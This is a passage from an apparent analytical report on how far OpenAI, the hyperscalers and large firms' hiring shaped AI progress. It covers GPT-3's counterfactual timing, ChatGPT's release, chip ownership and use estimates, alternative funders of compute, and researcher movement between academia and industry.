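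He also uses the same six-month figure for how much GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of only six months. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3's publication, already knowing about GPT-3. If that knowledge saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have arrived about 13 months after GPT-3. For the delay to be only six months, another developer would have had to be much closer than DeepMind, and there is no sign of one. Six months may be a fair guess for rediscovering the scaling laws, but a year or so seems more likely for the model itself.

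### Google had the means but not the conviction

A lack of resources does not explain why Google took until late 2021 to surpass GPT-3. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3's release, Google published a chatbot called Meena, whose training took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, a third of what GPT-3 needed. Google also designed its own AI chips and employed many of the field's best engineers.

Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind did not appreciate how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked on language models, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but she was unsure it would have been a priority. She expected somebody to reach the same scale eventually but would not guess when.

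A large company might have hesitated to bet on scale because the scaling laws predicted only a lower error in guessing the next token. A manager with a fixed number of chips would have had to justify using them for that instead of for search or translation. OpenAI had fewer competing uses for its chips, and its leaders already believed that scale would produce general abilities, so they didn't need to see a product first.

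However, belief in scaling seems to spread quickly once somebody has shown results. DeepMind, which was already paying some attention to scaling, surpassed GPT-3 in seven months. Google took about 18 months, and by late 2022 Cottier thought Google was probably putting more resources into language models than either OpenAI or DeepMind. If disbelief was the main obstacle, any convincing demonstration could have removed it, including a less dramatic one from another laboratory.

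### OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers

OpenAI was a small laboratory in 2020, with a little over a hundred employees, but it had Microsoft's backing to build GPT-3. Microsoft had agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and had become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia chips in a cluster that Microsoft supplied.

OpenAI relied mainly on donations, roughly $130 million in total, before it began taking outside investment in 2019. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost $49 million, more than a third of that total. OpenAI might conceivably have built the model on donations alone, but it would have had very little money left for anything else, including a second attempt.

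If only Microsoft had been missing, Google or Amazon could have rented OpenAI similar hardware, although it is less certain that either would have invested on comparable terms. In the early-removal scenario, none of the three would have been available. GPT-3 is therefore poor evidence that small laboratories can do without large firms.

It also shows that having the computers was not enough. In February 2020, Microsoft researchers published Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion weights and was the largest language model of its type until GPT-3. They worked for the company that ran the cluster, yet OpenAI made the next tenfold jump in size.

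### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

EleutherAI is the best example of a group that believed in scale but lacked the computers to pursue it. Its founders, a handful of AI enthusiasts, met on the chat service Discord and set out in July 2020 to build an open version of GPT-3. They began with chips that Google lent to researchers for free. According to VentureBeat, they concluded that even with this generous allowance, training a model of GPT-3's size would take at least two years.

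In January 2021, CoreWeave, then a cryptocurrency miner with a small cloud business, offered the volunteers Nvidia chips. Neither side paid the other, and CoreWeave wanted people who knew how to train large models to test its new hardware. By July 2021 the volunteers had code that could handle 175 billion weights (EleutherAI, 2021), but a global chip shortage had delayed the machines.

When the cluster was ready, late in 2021, the team took two weeks to get the connections between the chips working. The training run then crashed more than once because they had forgotten to clear space for saved copies of the model, according to EleutherAI's account of its second year. They finished GPT-NeoX-20B in January 2022. The model has 20 billion weights, and training it on about 400 billion tokens of text took some 5 × 10²² operations, roughly 15% of GPT-3's total. In its announcement, EleutherAI (2022)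 again blamed months of shipping delays.

Sid Black, the model's main developer, estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team already had the skills to succeed if it had enough chips. Cottier thinks this is overconfident, because a full-size attempt would have brought problems that the team never had to face, but he still puts the chance that it would have succeeded by February 2022, given enough chips, above 20%.

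EleutherAI never trained a larger model, for reasons other than the shortage of chips. Several leaders left after the release, some to found an AI safety company called Conjecture and others to join OpenAI or the image-model company Stability AI. The group says it was hard to keep volunteers who were learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, or to get anyone to do boring work unpaid. By the end of 2022, other developers had also released open models as large as GPT-3, including BLOOM, which French public agencies helped fund. The volunteers had wanted such models mainly to study them, so they no longer had to train their own.

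EleutherAI achieved a surprising amount for a group with no budget, but it always depended on the large firms. It copied many of its training settings from the GPT-3 paper and built on free software from Nvidia and Microsoft. Its experience suggests that people outside the largest firms could have done much of the engineering if someone had already shown them what to build and given them the chips.

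### ChatGPT was a separate decision

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It used a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences, without a new leap in scale. Software developers had been able to pay for access to similar models for months, but OpenAI now offered a chatbot to everyone for free. The effect of that decision is a separate question from the effect of OpenAI's existence, since a world in which OpenAI builds the same models but doesn't release a chatbot that winter is quite different from one without OpenAI.

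Google could probably have released something comparable first. It had announced LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021 and had PaLM by the end of that year. But by autumn 2022 it had offered the public only a small, restricted trial of LaMDA. Turc told Cottier that Google kept LaMDA back mainly because of ethical concerns and that her managers were "genuinely worried" about misuse. Google also had commercial reasons to hold back, because it had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect. Two of the engineers behind its chatbots, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had already left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022.

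Anthropic also had a chatbot, having trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. By its own later account, it decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, because it wanted to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. It launched Claude publicly in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed. ChatGPT was therefore part of the reason for the launch, and the date does not show when Anthropic would have released Claude otherwise.

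OpenAI itself might have been the next to act. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If it had skipped ChatGPT and built a chatbot on GPT-4, the public would have waited about four months longer and got a more capable system. Without OpenAI at all, the wait is harder to estimate. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so removing OpenAI early enough would probably remove Claude as well, leaving Google, Meta and companies like Character.AI.

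Not every chatbot would have had ChatGPT's effect. Meta put BlenderBot 3, built on OPT-175B, online for Americans in August 2022, and most people soon forgot about it. Character.AI drew devoted users but did not set off a rush of investment. To replace ChatGPT, someone would have needed a model useful for everyday work and the willingness to let millions of people try it for free.

ChatGPT's release almost certainly brought investment forward. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been flat at $3.6 billion to $3.8 billion a quarter in the second half of 2022, then reached $10.3 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2023. Google reorganised its AI work within months and opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Some of the spending would have come anyway. Microsoft was reportedly already discussing a further large investment in OpenAI before ChatGPT came out, and Nvidia had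 a much better chip, the H100, just coming to market. GPT-4 would also have impressed investors in the spring. These dates don't allow a precise estimate, but they fit an acceleration of several months to a year better than one of many years.

### A few believers, or a crowd close behind?

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that a small number of believers drove the whole field. DeepMind's founders set out to build general AI in 2010, and OpenAI's did so in 2015, when many academics considered the aim disreputable and investors saw little money in it. On this view, ordinary companies would have improved translation and search for decades without trying to build a general system. In 2023 one defender of this view said that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all shut down, others would not necessarily replace them.

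The history of GPT-3 partly supports the view that believers in scale mattered. The laboratory that first made the jump to that scale was unusually committed to the idea, and it was not one of the companies with the most chips. The bet on scale therefore looks like one of Clancy's fragile ideas.

However, language models were already growing quickly before GPT-3. The largest had 1.5 billion weights in February 2019 (OpenAI's GPT-2) and 17 billion a year later (Microsoft's Turing-NLG), with models from Nvidia and Google in between. If that growth had continued, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, eight or nine months after OpenAI did. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points, and the trend partly depended on OpenAI's own work, since Nvidia based its model on GPT-2. But it shows that several companies were already building larger models, each taking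 a step that its managers could justify by the previous one, so the growth could have continued without any one person believing in general AI.

How much the believers mattered therefore depends on when we imagine them disappearing. By 2023 their view was no longer unusual, and companies with no such founding mission had a commercial reason to copy them, so the prediction that nobody would replace the three laboratories looks doubtful. Their absence might have delayed the field by a year or two in 2019, but the delay could have been much longer in 2012, because a less committed company would have had no series of steadily improving language models to extend.

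The case for close rivals is also weaker without the largest technology firms. Every developer that surpassed GPT-3 by the end of 2021 belonged to Google's parent, Microsoft or Nvidia. The strongest example outside that group is AI21 Labs, which announced a model about as good as GPT-3 in August 2021, when it had reportedly raised just $34.5 million. But AI21 had OpenAI's paper to work from and used Nvidia's training software, so its success is better evidence that a small company could follow cheaply than that it would have gone first.

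## Could anyone else have paid for the computing power?

Other investors could have paid for GPT-3's computing power, and perhaps for GPT-4's about a year later than OpenAI did. Today's data centres would be much harder for other investors to fund. Four companies plan to spend over $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, several times as much as the largest alternative buyers combined. If one of the four were missing, the others would probably buy most of its chips, but if none of them had ever invested in AI, there would have been far fewer chips to buy.

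### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its earlier estimate was about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The exact share is therefore uncertain by a few percentage points, but both estimates show a rise.

Google owns the most AI computing power, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those 5 million come from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself. All Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

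No public register lists who owns which chips, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales. Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Financial analysts estimate how that half divides among them, and Epoch AI checks the result against what each company says it spends. It then converts dollars into chips, allowing for the discount of 5% to 10% that the largest buyers reportedly get. If h is their share of the market and d is the discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

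(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at 50%, this comes to 3% to 6% more chips per dollar. The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. For example, Epoch AI used its judgement to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales from 11% to about 13%, because Meta's spending had grown so fast. The hyperscalers' combined share is probably more reliable than any single company's, since Nvidia's own statements constrain the total.

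The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit, based only on a chip's maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic and not on its memory or software. The estimates count chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be months before anyone switches them on.

### Who uses them

Owning chips is different from using them to build leading models. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five American developers in December 2025. The estimates cover research, training and running models for customers.

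| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure rests on the best evidence, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, is 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, coming mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors how much power it thought Anthropic had. Still, a single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, had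 about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the running total, assuming a chip takes three months to install. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share was 51%, so the developers probably used less than half, but this is not certain.

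Much of the rest went to smaller developers, image and video models, and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Meta was reportedly using about half of its chips for recommendations in mid-2025. A frontier developer that lost its supplier could have outbid some of these users. Without Google's quarter of the chips, about 12 million H100-equivalents would still have been running, twice what the five developers used. Without the chips of all five hyperscalers, about 4.6 million would have remained, less than the five developers used.

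This slack may not last. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and those growth rates continue, they will use about 80% within five years. Taking chips from other uses would then no longer make up for a missing supplier.

### One missing buyer

Google's quarter of the world's chips does not mean that there would have been a quarter fewer chips without Google. Some would have gone to other buyers. To see how this works, suppose that when prices fall by 1%, the remaining buyers want 1% more chips and manufacturers make 1% fewer. If a buyer with a share s of the market leaves, then:

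new production = old production × √(1 − s)

If s is 25%, production and prices both fall by 13%, and the remaining buyers get 15% more chips. If s is 71%, production falls by 46%. These figures are based on invented responses to price, and the real responses vary with time. Over a few months, manufacturers can hardly change their output, so the remaining buyers would get nearly all the spare chips. Over several years, manufacturers would build fewer factories.

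Recent shortages suggest that other buyers would have taken up the chips quickly. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply".

Google is harder to replace than this simple model implies, because most of its capacity comes from TPUs, the chips it designs. Without Google, there would be no TPUs for another company to buy. But TSMC could have used the same production lines to make Nvidia's chips, so losing Google would probably have affected cost and supplier choice more than total capacity.

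Designing a chip costs about the same whether Nvidia sells ten thousand of them or a million, so losing several large buyers would also have raised the design cost per chip. Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025. With half the sales, it would have had to charge more for each chip or spend less on the next design. Even if the remaining buyers paid less at first, the chips available to everyone five years later could have been slower than they would otherwise have been.

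### How many months of growth?

The hyperscalers' share looks less decisive next to the speed at which the total grows. By this report's own arithmetic, if the world's stock of AI computing power multiplies by g every year, the time it takes to regrow after losing a share s is:

months = 12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g

If the stock triples every year, as it did in 2025, losing 71% of it would set the world back by a little over 13 months, and losing only Google's quarter of it by about 3 months.

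Slower growth would make these delays longer. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, quarterly additions have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. If growth in the whole stock settles at a factor of 2.5 a year, the delays become 16 and 4 months. The remaining owners' stock has also grown more slowly than the hyperscalers', so their share fell from 37% to 29% in seven quarters. If that gap in growth is included too, replacing the hyperscalers' 71% would take about 19 months.

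The calculation assumes that the chips vanish and that nobody buys replacements any faster than before. In the present-removal scenario, the chips would survive and whoever bought the data centres could switch the chips back on, so the delay could be shorter. But the calculation also assumes that Nvidia and TSMC would keep expanding after losing their largest customers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. Suppliers plan factories and power stations around orders of that size.

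The arithmetic fails completely if the firms are removed early, because it assumes that growth would have happened whoever was buying. The hyperscalers paid for much of that growth. Their annual capital spending, which goes into long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Most of the chips are also very new. Even if chips never wore out, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. So the 71% share mostly reflects who was buying in 2024 and 2025, when the boom was well under way.

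If computing power had grown more slowly without these firms, the delay would have lengthened every year. If it had doubled each year instead of tripling, growth that actually took five years would have taken almost eight, and the delay would have lengthened by seven months for every year of actual growth. If spending had stayed flat and chips had delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, the computing power added annually would have taken about four years to triple. Even 30% is a generous assumption, since the hyperscalers' orders paid for part of that improvement. Nobody knows how fast computing power would have grown without these firms, but a one-time delay of 13 months is almost certainly too low an estimate.

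### Who else had the money?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined forecasts for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. Some of this goes to warehouses and ordinary computing. The credit research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75% of hyperscalers' capital spending is for AI. Silicon Canals applies that share to these four companies and gets roughly $540 billion.

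The largest alternatives are much smaller:

| Source of money | Amount | Compared with the four companies' 2026 spending |
|---|---:|---:|
| SpaceX, capital spending, 2026 | $88 billion | 12% |
| OpenAI, computing bill, 2026 | $50 billion | 7% |
| CoreWeave, capital spending, 2026 | $30–35 billion | 4–5% |
| National AI projects, purchases from Nvidia, 2025 | about $30 billion | 4% |
| Gamers, purchases from Nvidia, year to January 2025 | $11 billion | 2% |

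These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. OpenAI pays most of its bill to cloud companies, which use the income to cover their own spending. The figure for national projects is a rough calculation from Epoch AI, which reports that they made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Governments promote these projects, but companies usually own them.

SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI and went public in June 2026, is the most impressive newcomer. It plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, mainly on data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. That would be more than Amazon spends now, although SpaceX is not usually listed as a hyperscaler. But SpaceX can raise this money because others have already shown that people will pay for AI, so its plans are weak evidence that anyone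 would have spent so much without that example.

Venture capital could easily have paid for the early models. In 2023 and 2024, venture investors worldwide put roughly $300 billion a year into companies of every kind, about 6,000 times what GPT-3 cost. But that entire sum would have covered less than half of the four companies' spending in 2026. Venture investors also prefer businesses that need little equipment, and they usually leave the financing of data centres to lenders.

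Sovereign wealth funds, which invest money on behalf of states, manage more than $10 trillion. They could have paid for almost any of this computing power, but they would have needed a reason to buy chips. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi promised $60 billion to SoftBank's Vision Fund, whose founder, Masayoshi Son, talked constantly about superhuman AI. The fund put much of its money into companies such as Uber and WeWork. It also bought almost 5% of Nvidia, but sold it all in early 2019, a year and a half before GPT-3. Despite its money and Son's enthusiasm, the fund did not make the bet that OpenAI and Microsoft made in the summer of 2019.

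Other American companies also had money to invest. The five hyperscalers accounted for only 13% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Analysts expect their share to reach 52% by 2028. Oil companies, carmakers and telephone networks could have built data centres, but they had no cloud customers, and few had engineers who knew how to use the chips.

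The hyperscalers also had large profits from advertising, software and retail, so they could spend for years without persuading a bank that AI would be profitable. That advantage is shrinking, as the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. With Oracle, they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Outside investors therefore already supply part of the money, but they are lending to companies whose other businesses could repay them. They probably would not have lent as much, or as cheaply, to a new company that had only data centres.

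### CoreWeave as a replacement

CoreWeave, which lent chips to EleutherAI, shows how fast a specialist cloud company can grow. It had 17,000 graphics chips at the end of 2022, 53,000 a year later and 250,000 at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 it had about half a million, equivalent to about 850,000 H100s, including chips not yet installed. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such companies in America and Europe combined.

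That is only about 4% of the world total, but training a single model takes much less. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. CoreWeave had roughly 44,000 H100s at the end of 2023, which could have done that many operations in about 13 days at 40% of full speed. Sixteen months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, one company outside the hyperscalers owned enough chips to repeat the run several times a year. But the chips were in several places, and customers had already rented most of them.

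CoreWeave is not an independent test of whether others could have paid, because Microsoft alone provided 62% of its revenue in 2024 and Nvidia was an investor as well as its supplier. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports specialist clouds partly to keep a few giant customers from dominating its market. If one hyperscaler disappeared, Nvidia would therefore have the money and a motive to help others replace it. But if all the hyperscalers had been absent since the early 2010s, Nvidia would have had much less money to lend, and CoreWeave would have lacked its main customer.

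### Games, phones and CUDA

In the early 2010s Nvidia made most of its money from people who played video games, so it did not need the hyperscalers. It used some of that money to develop CUDA, software that lets programmers use a graphics card for general calculations. Before CUDA came out in 2007, researchers had to write such calculations as drawing instructions. Nvidia put the necessary circuits into ordinary gaming cards, which raised its costs for years before many customers wanted the feature. This is why two cards from a shop were enough to train AlexNet in 2012.

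Other people were working on the same problem. CUDA grew partly out of Brook, a programming system from Stanford, and Nvidia hired Brook's main author, Ian Buck. AMD, the other big maker of graphics cards, released its own tools at about the same time, and an open alternative called OpenCL followed in 2008. None was as convenient as CUDA, partly because Nvidia kept paying for libraries and support. If Nvidia had not persisted, researchers would probably still have had usable tools within a few years, but fewer might have bothered to learn them.

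Demand for games could also have funded some further progress in hardware. In the year to January 2020, Nvidia sold $5.5 billion of gaming products and only $3 billion of data-centre products. Phones brought in about half of TSMC's revenue as late as 2020, and so paid for much of the progress in making smaller transistors. In the early-removal scenario, researchers would still have had better graphics cards every couple of years, but they might not have had chips like the V100s used to train GPT-3, with special circuits for neural networks and fast connections between thousands of units.

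After 2020 these markets were too small. By the year to January 2025, Nvidia's gaming revenue had roughly doubled to $11 billion, while its data-centre revenue had grown almost fortyfold to $115 billion.

Recommender systems look like a better source of demand, since companies would want them even if nobody believed in language models. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta ordered extra chips in 2022 to improve recommendations for its short videos and later found them useful for training language models. Such demand could have supported chip production if OpenAI or DeepMind had never existed, but much of it comes from Meta and Google, so it disappears with them in the early-removal scenario. Of the large buyers left, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has the most obvious need for recommender systems.

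### Is there AI without the cloud companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's concentration, argues that large-scale AI depends on the biggest technology firms at every stage. Developers need more and more computing power, so they make deals with the companies that own it. Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap access to its cloud in return for billions of dollars in commitments and a share of future revenue. Even a new cloud company such as CoreWeave depends on the large firms it competes with.

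The institute expects the cloud companies to benefit however the technology develops. If computing power stays scarce, they control the supply. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less to produce, so people use AI more and the cloud companies sell more computing overall. By this argument, DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025 did not weaken their position, because running it still took many chips.

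Developers have since become less dependent on any one supplier. When the institute wrote, Microsoft's was the only cloud service that offered OpenAI's models to other businesses. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon, and Amazon now offers OpenAI's models too. Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026 and agreed to rent a whole data centre from SpaceX, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its entire computing bill for 2025. It has also ordered $21 billion of TPUs through Broadcom, which helps Google make them.

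These deals make it more plausible that AI could do without any single cloud company, but they are much weaker evidence that it could do without all of them. Epoch AI points out that both developers still rent virtually all of their computing power, mostly from hyperscalers. Google designed even the chips that Anthropic is buying for itself.

But the institute's evidence mainly concerns who has bargaining power now. A developer may rent computing power because it is convenient, even if it could have obtained it another way. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's recent chips costs at least $30,000 to $40,000 to buy and about $3 an hour to rent, or $26,000 for a year of continuous use. A buyer therefore pays more than a year's rent upfront, plus the cost of a building and a power supply. That was a strong reason for a young company to rent in 2020 or 2023, but it is a much smaller obstacle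 for Anthropic, which has $81.3 billion from its public offering.

The hyperscalers also depend on AI developers for demand. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia disclosed that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Microsoft and Oracle therefore bought some of their chips because OpenAI promised to use them, and would probably have bought fewer without it. Part of what looks like the hyperscalers' contribution belongs to the developers that rent from them.

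## Would the researchers have done the same work elsewhere?

Most of the people who built today's AI systems would probably have worked on AI without the largest firms, but they would have got less done. Many were already studying neural networks at universities when the firms hired them. The firms gave them thousands of chips, engineers to keep the chips running, and colleagues who had trained big models before.

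Without the firms, AI could have kept most of its researchers and still fallen far behind, because losses in the number of researchers and in their productivity multiply. As a made-up example, suppose 80% of the researchers had still gone into AI, but each had worked half as fast. The field would have moved at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its actual pace, so ten years of progress would have taken 25.

### From universities to firms

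*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021 by linking their papers to government employment records. It counts every employer other than a college or university as industry. By this measure, 48% of AI researchers already worked in industry in 2001, when Google was three years old, and 68% did in 2019.

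Few academics leave for industry in any one year, though the yearly rate rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. At 3.4% a year, 29% of a group would leave within ten years. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years, and some returned to academia.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, used publication records to trace researchers' moves between universities and industry. They found a growing net flow from elite universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They also estimated that, among researchers still at universities, specialists in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave in a given year. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a more extreme result from a model based on nearly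 seven million papers. The most cited researchers who were about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations who were ten years into theirs.

These people had chosen AI, and done well at it, before a large firm hired them, which suggests they would have worked on it anyway. The argument is weaker for those who entered the field later, when students could see the salaries. According to Stanford HAI, 76 new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went to industry in 2010 and 72 to academia. In 2024, the figures were 288 and 145. Without the industry jobs, many of the later students might have studied something else, because universities were hiring far too few people to employ them all.

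More recently, though, industry's share of these new PhDs fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, because academic hiring nearly doubled while industry hiring barely changed. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the usual story of a brain drain. But the numbers are small and cover only graduates' first jobs.

The largest firms also employed only a small share of recent PhD graduates. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 computer scientists to their online career profiles. The share of PhD graduates working for Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM three years after graduation rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020. Akcigit and colleagues find that moves by younger academics to large, established companies rose by almost half after 2017, while moves to other companies stayed flat. But they define an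 established company as one at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google turned 20 only in 2018, so part of the rise may come from Google being newly counted as established.

The large firms also turned away people who were about as good as those they hired. Miserocchi and colleagues studied 18,000 first-time authors at ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers. They compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. Acceptance near the borderline is partly luck, so the firms were often choosing between people of similar ability. Other laboratories could have found enough such people to staff them if somebody had paid for it.

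### Did the firms make them more productive?

Moving to a firm looks harmful if we count papers. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers and obtaining more than six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall over five years, and a smaller fall of 46% for AI papers. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because researchers choose the six firms over academic jobs. They are cautious about this figure because researchers trying to get hired might publish unusually fast just before a move.

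Firms keep much of their work secret, so they may have done research that never appeared in a paper. If the firms had been removed early, researchers who stayed at universities would have had fewer chips, but everyone else could have read more of what they found.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Miserocchi and colleagues report that after researchers moved to one of the six firms, they wrote more AI papers that ranked in the top tenth by citations, but fewer such papers in other areas of computer science. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations rose at first, but the gain faded over about ten years. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) reports that novelty and impact tend to fall. These results could all be true, since a researcher with access to a large cluster may write a few famous papers and many ordinary ones.

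None of these studies can show how much the chips helped. The firms hired people whose work was already improving quickly, and some of them would have written famous papers anywhere. Researchers also cite work more when they can use it immediately, which may favour a firm that releases a trained model with its paper.

### Why firms pay so much

Pay for top AI researchers has grown much faster in industry than at universities. In 2001, a researcher needed about $595,000 a year to be in the top 1% of earners in industry, and $301,000 in academia. By 2021, those figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, in 2015 dollars. More recently, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Briefly, *Why sky-high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future*).

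High pay does not necessarily mean that almost nobody else could do the work, because pay also depends on how much equipment a researcher's decisions affect. The Meta offer comes to $62.5 million a year, and Meta plans capital spending of about $140 billion in 2026. If the researcher helped Meta get 0.05% more out of that spending, the gain would cover the salary. At a laboratory with a $10 million cluster, the same person would have to make the cluster more than six times as productive to be worth that much.

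Very high pay is therefore partly a result of very large data centres. In the early-removal scenario, the same people would have been far cheaper to hire, and universities and small companies could have kept more of them. Even as a non-profit, OpenAI competed for a few. According to its tax filings, it paid Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

Large firms can also slow the field by hiring people away from rivals. One researcher might have stayed at his own start-up if Meta had never bid for him. It is hard to tell whether his move helped or hurt the field overall, because he would have had fewer chips at the start-up.

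### Laboratories founded by former staff

People who leave large firms provide a better test than publication counts, because they keep their skills but lose access to the firms' chips. The table lists some of the best-known laboratories they founded.

| Laboratory | Founded | Where the main founders had worked | Funding | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google, Stripe, universities | About $130 million in donations before outside investment in 2019 | GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 |
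| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | $124 million in its first round | First Claude trained in 2022 |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | €105 million in its first round | First open-weight model after five months |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI, Apple | $7 billion by August 2026 | No product by late August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | $2 billion in its first round | Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, in 2025 |
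| AMI Labs | 2025–26 | Meta | About $1 billion in its first round | Still at the research stage when it raised the money |

Mistral is the clearest case of researchers leaving large technology firms and continuing their work without them. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had helped write a well-known paper on how to divide computing power between model size and data. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had helped build the first Llama model. The three founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and in September they released a model with 7 billion weights that beat a Meta model almost twice its size on the tests they reported.

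Mistral was quick because its founders had already learned how to train large language models on their employers' chips. Mistral could still have existed if Meta and DeepMind had disappeared in April 2023, but if they had disappeared in 2012, Lample and Lacroix would not have built Llama and would have had to learn the same lessons elsewhere, probably more slowly. The founders' departures therefore show both that a firm is replaceable today and that it mattered in the past.

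Dario Amodei trained as a biophysicist, then worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins when he worked on OpenAI's scaling laws. Able scientists from other fields could evidently switch into AI within a few years, but Amodei and Kaplan gained their practical experience of very large models at companies that could pay for them.

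In an older example from the semiconductor industry, eight employees left William Shockley's laboratory in California in 1957 to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Axios' *Investing in the "AI mafias"* (2023) compares them with the Transformer's authors. By 1960 the industry could have lost Shockley's company without much trouble, but if he had never founded it, the eight might never have worked together. Even this doesn't prove that the integrated circuit would have arrived much later without his company, because Jack Kilby built one at Texas Instruments in 1958, a few months before Robert Noyce designed one at Fairchild.

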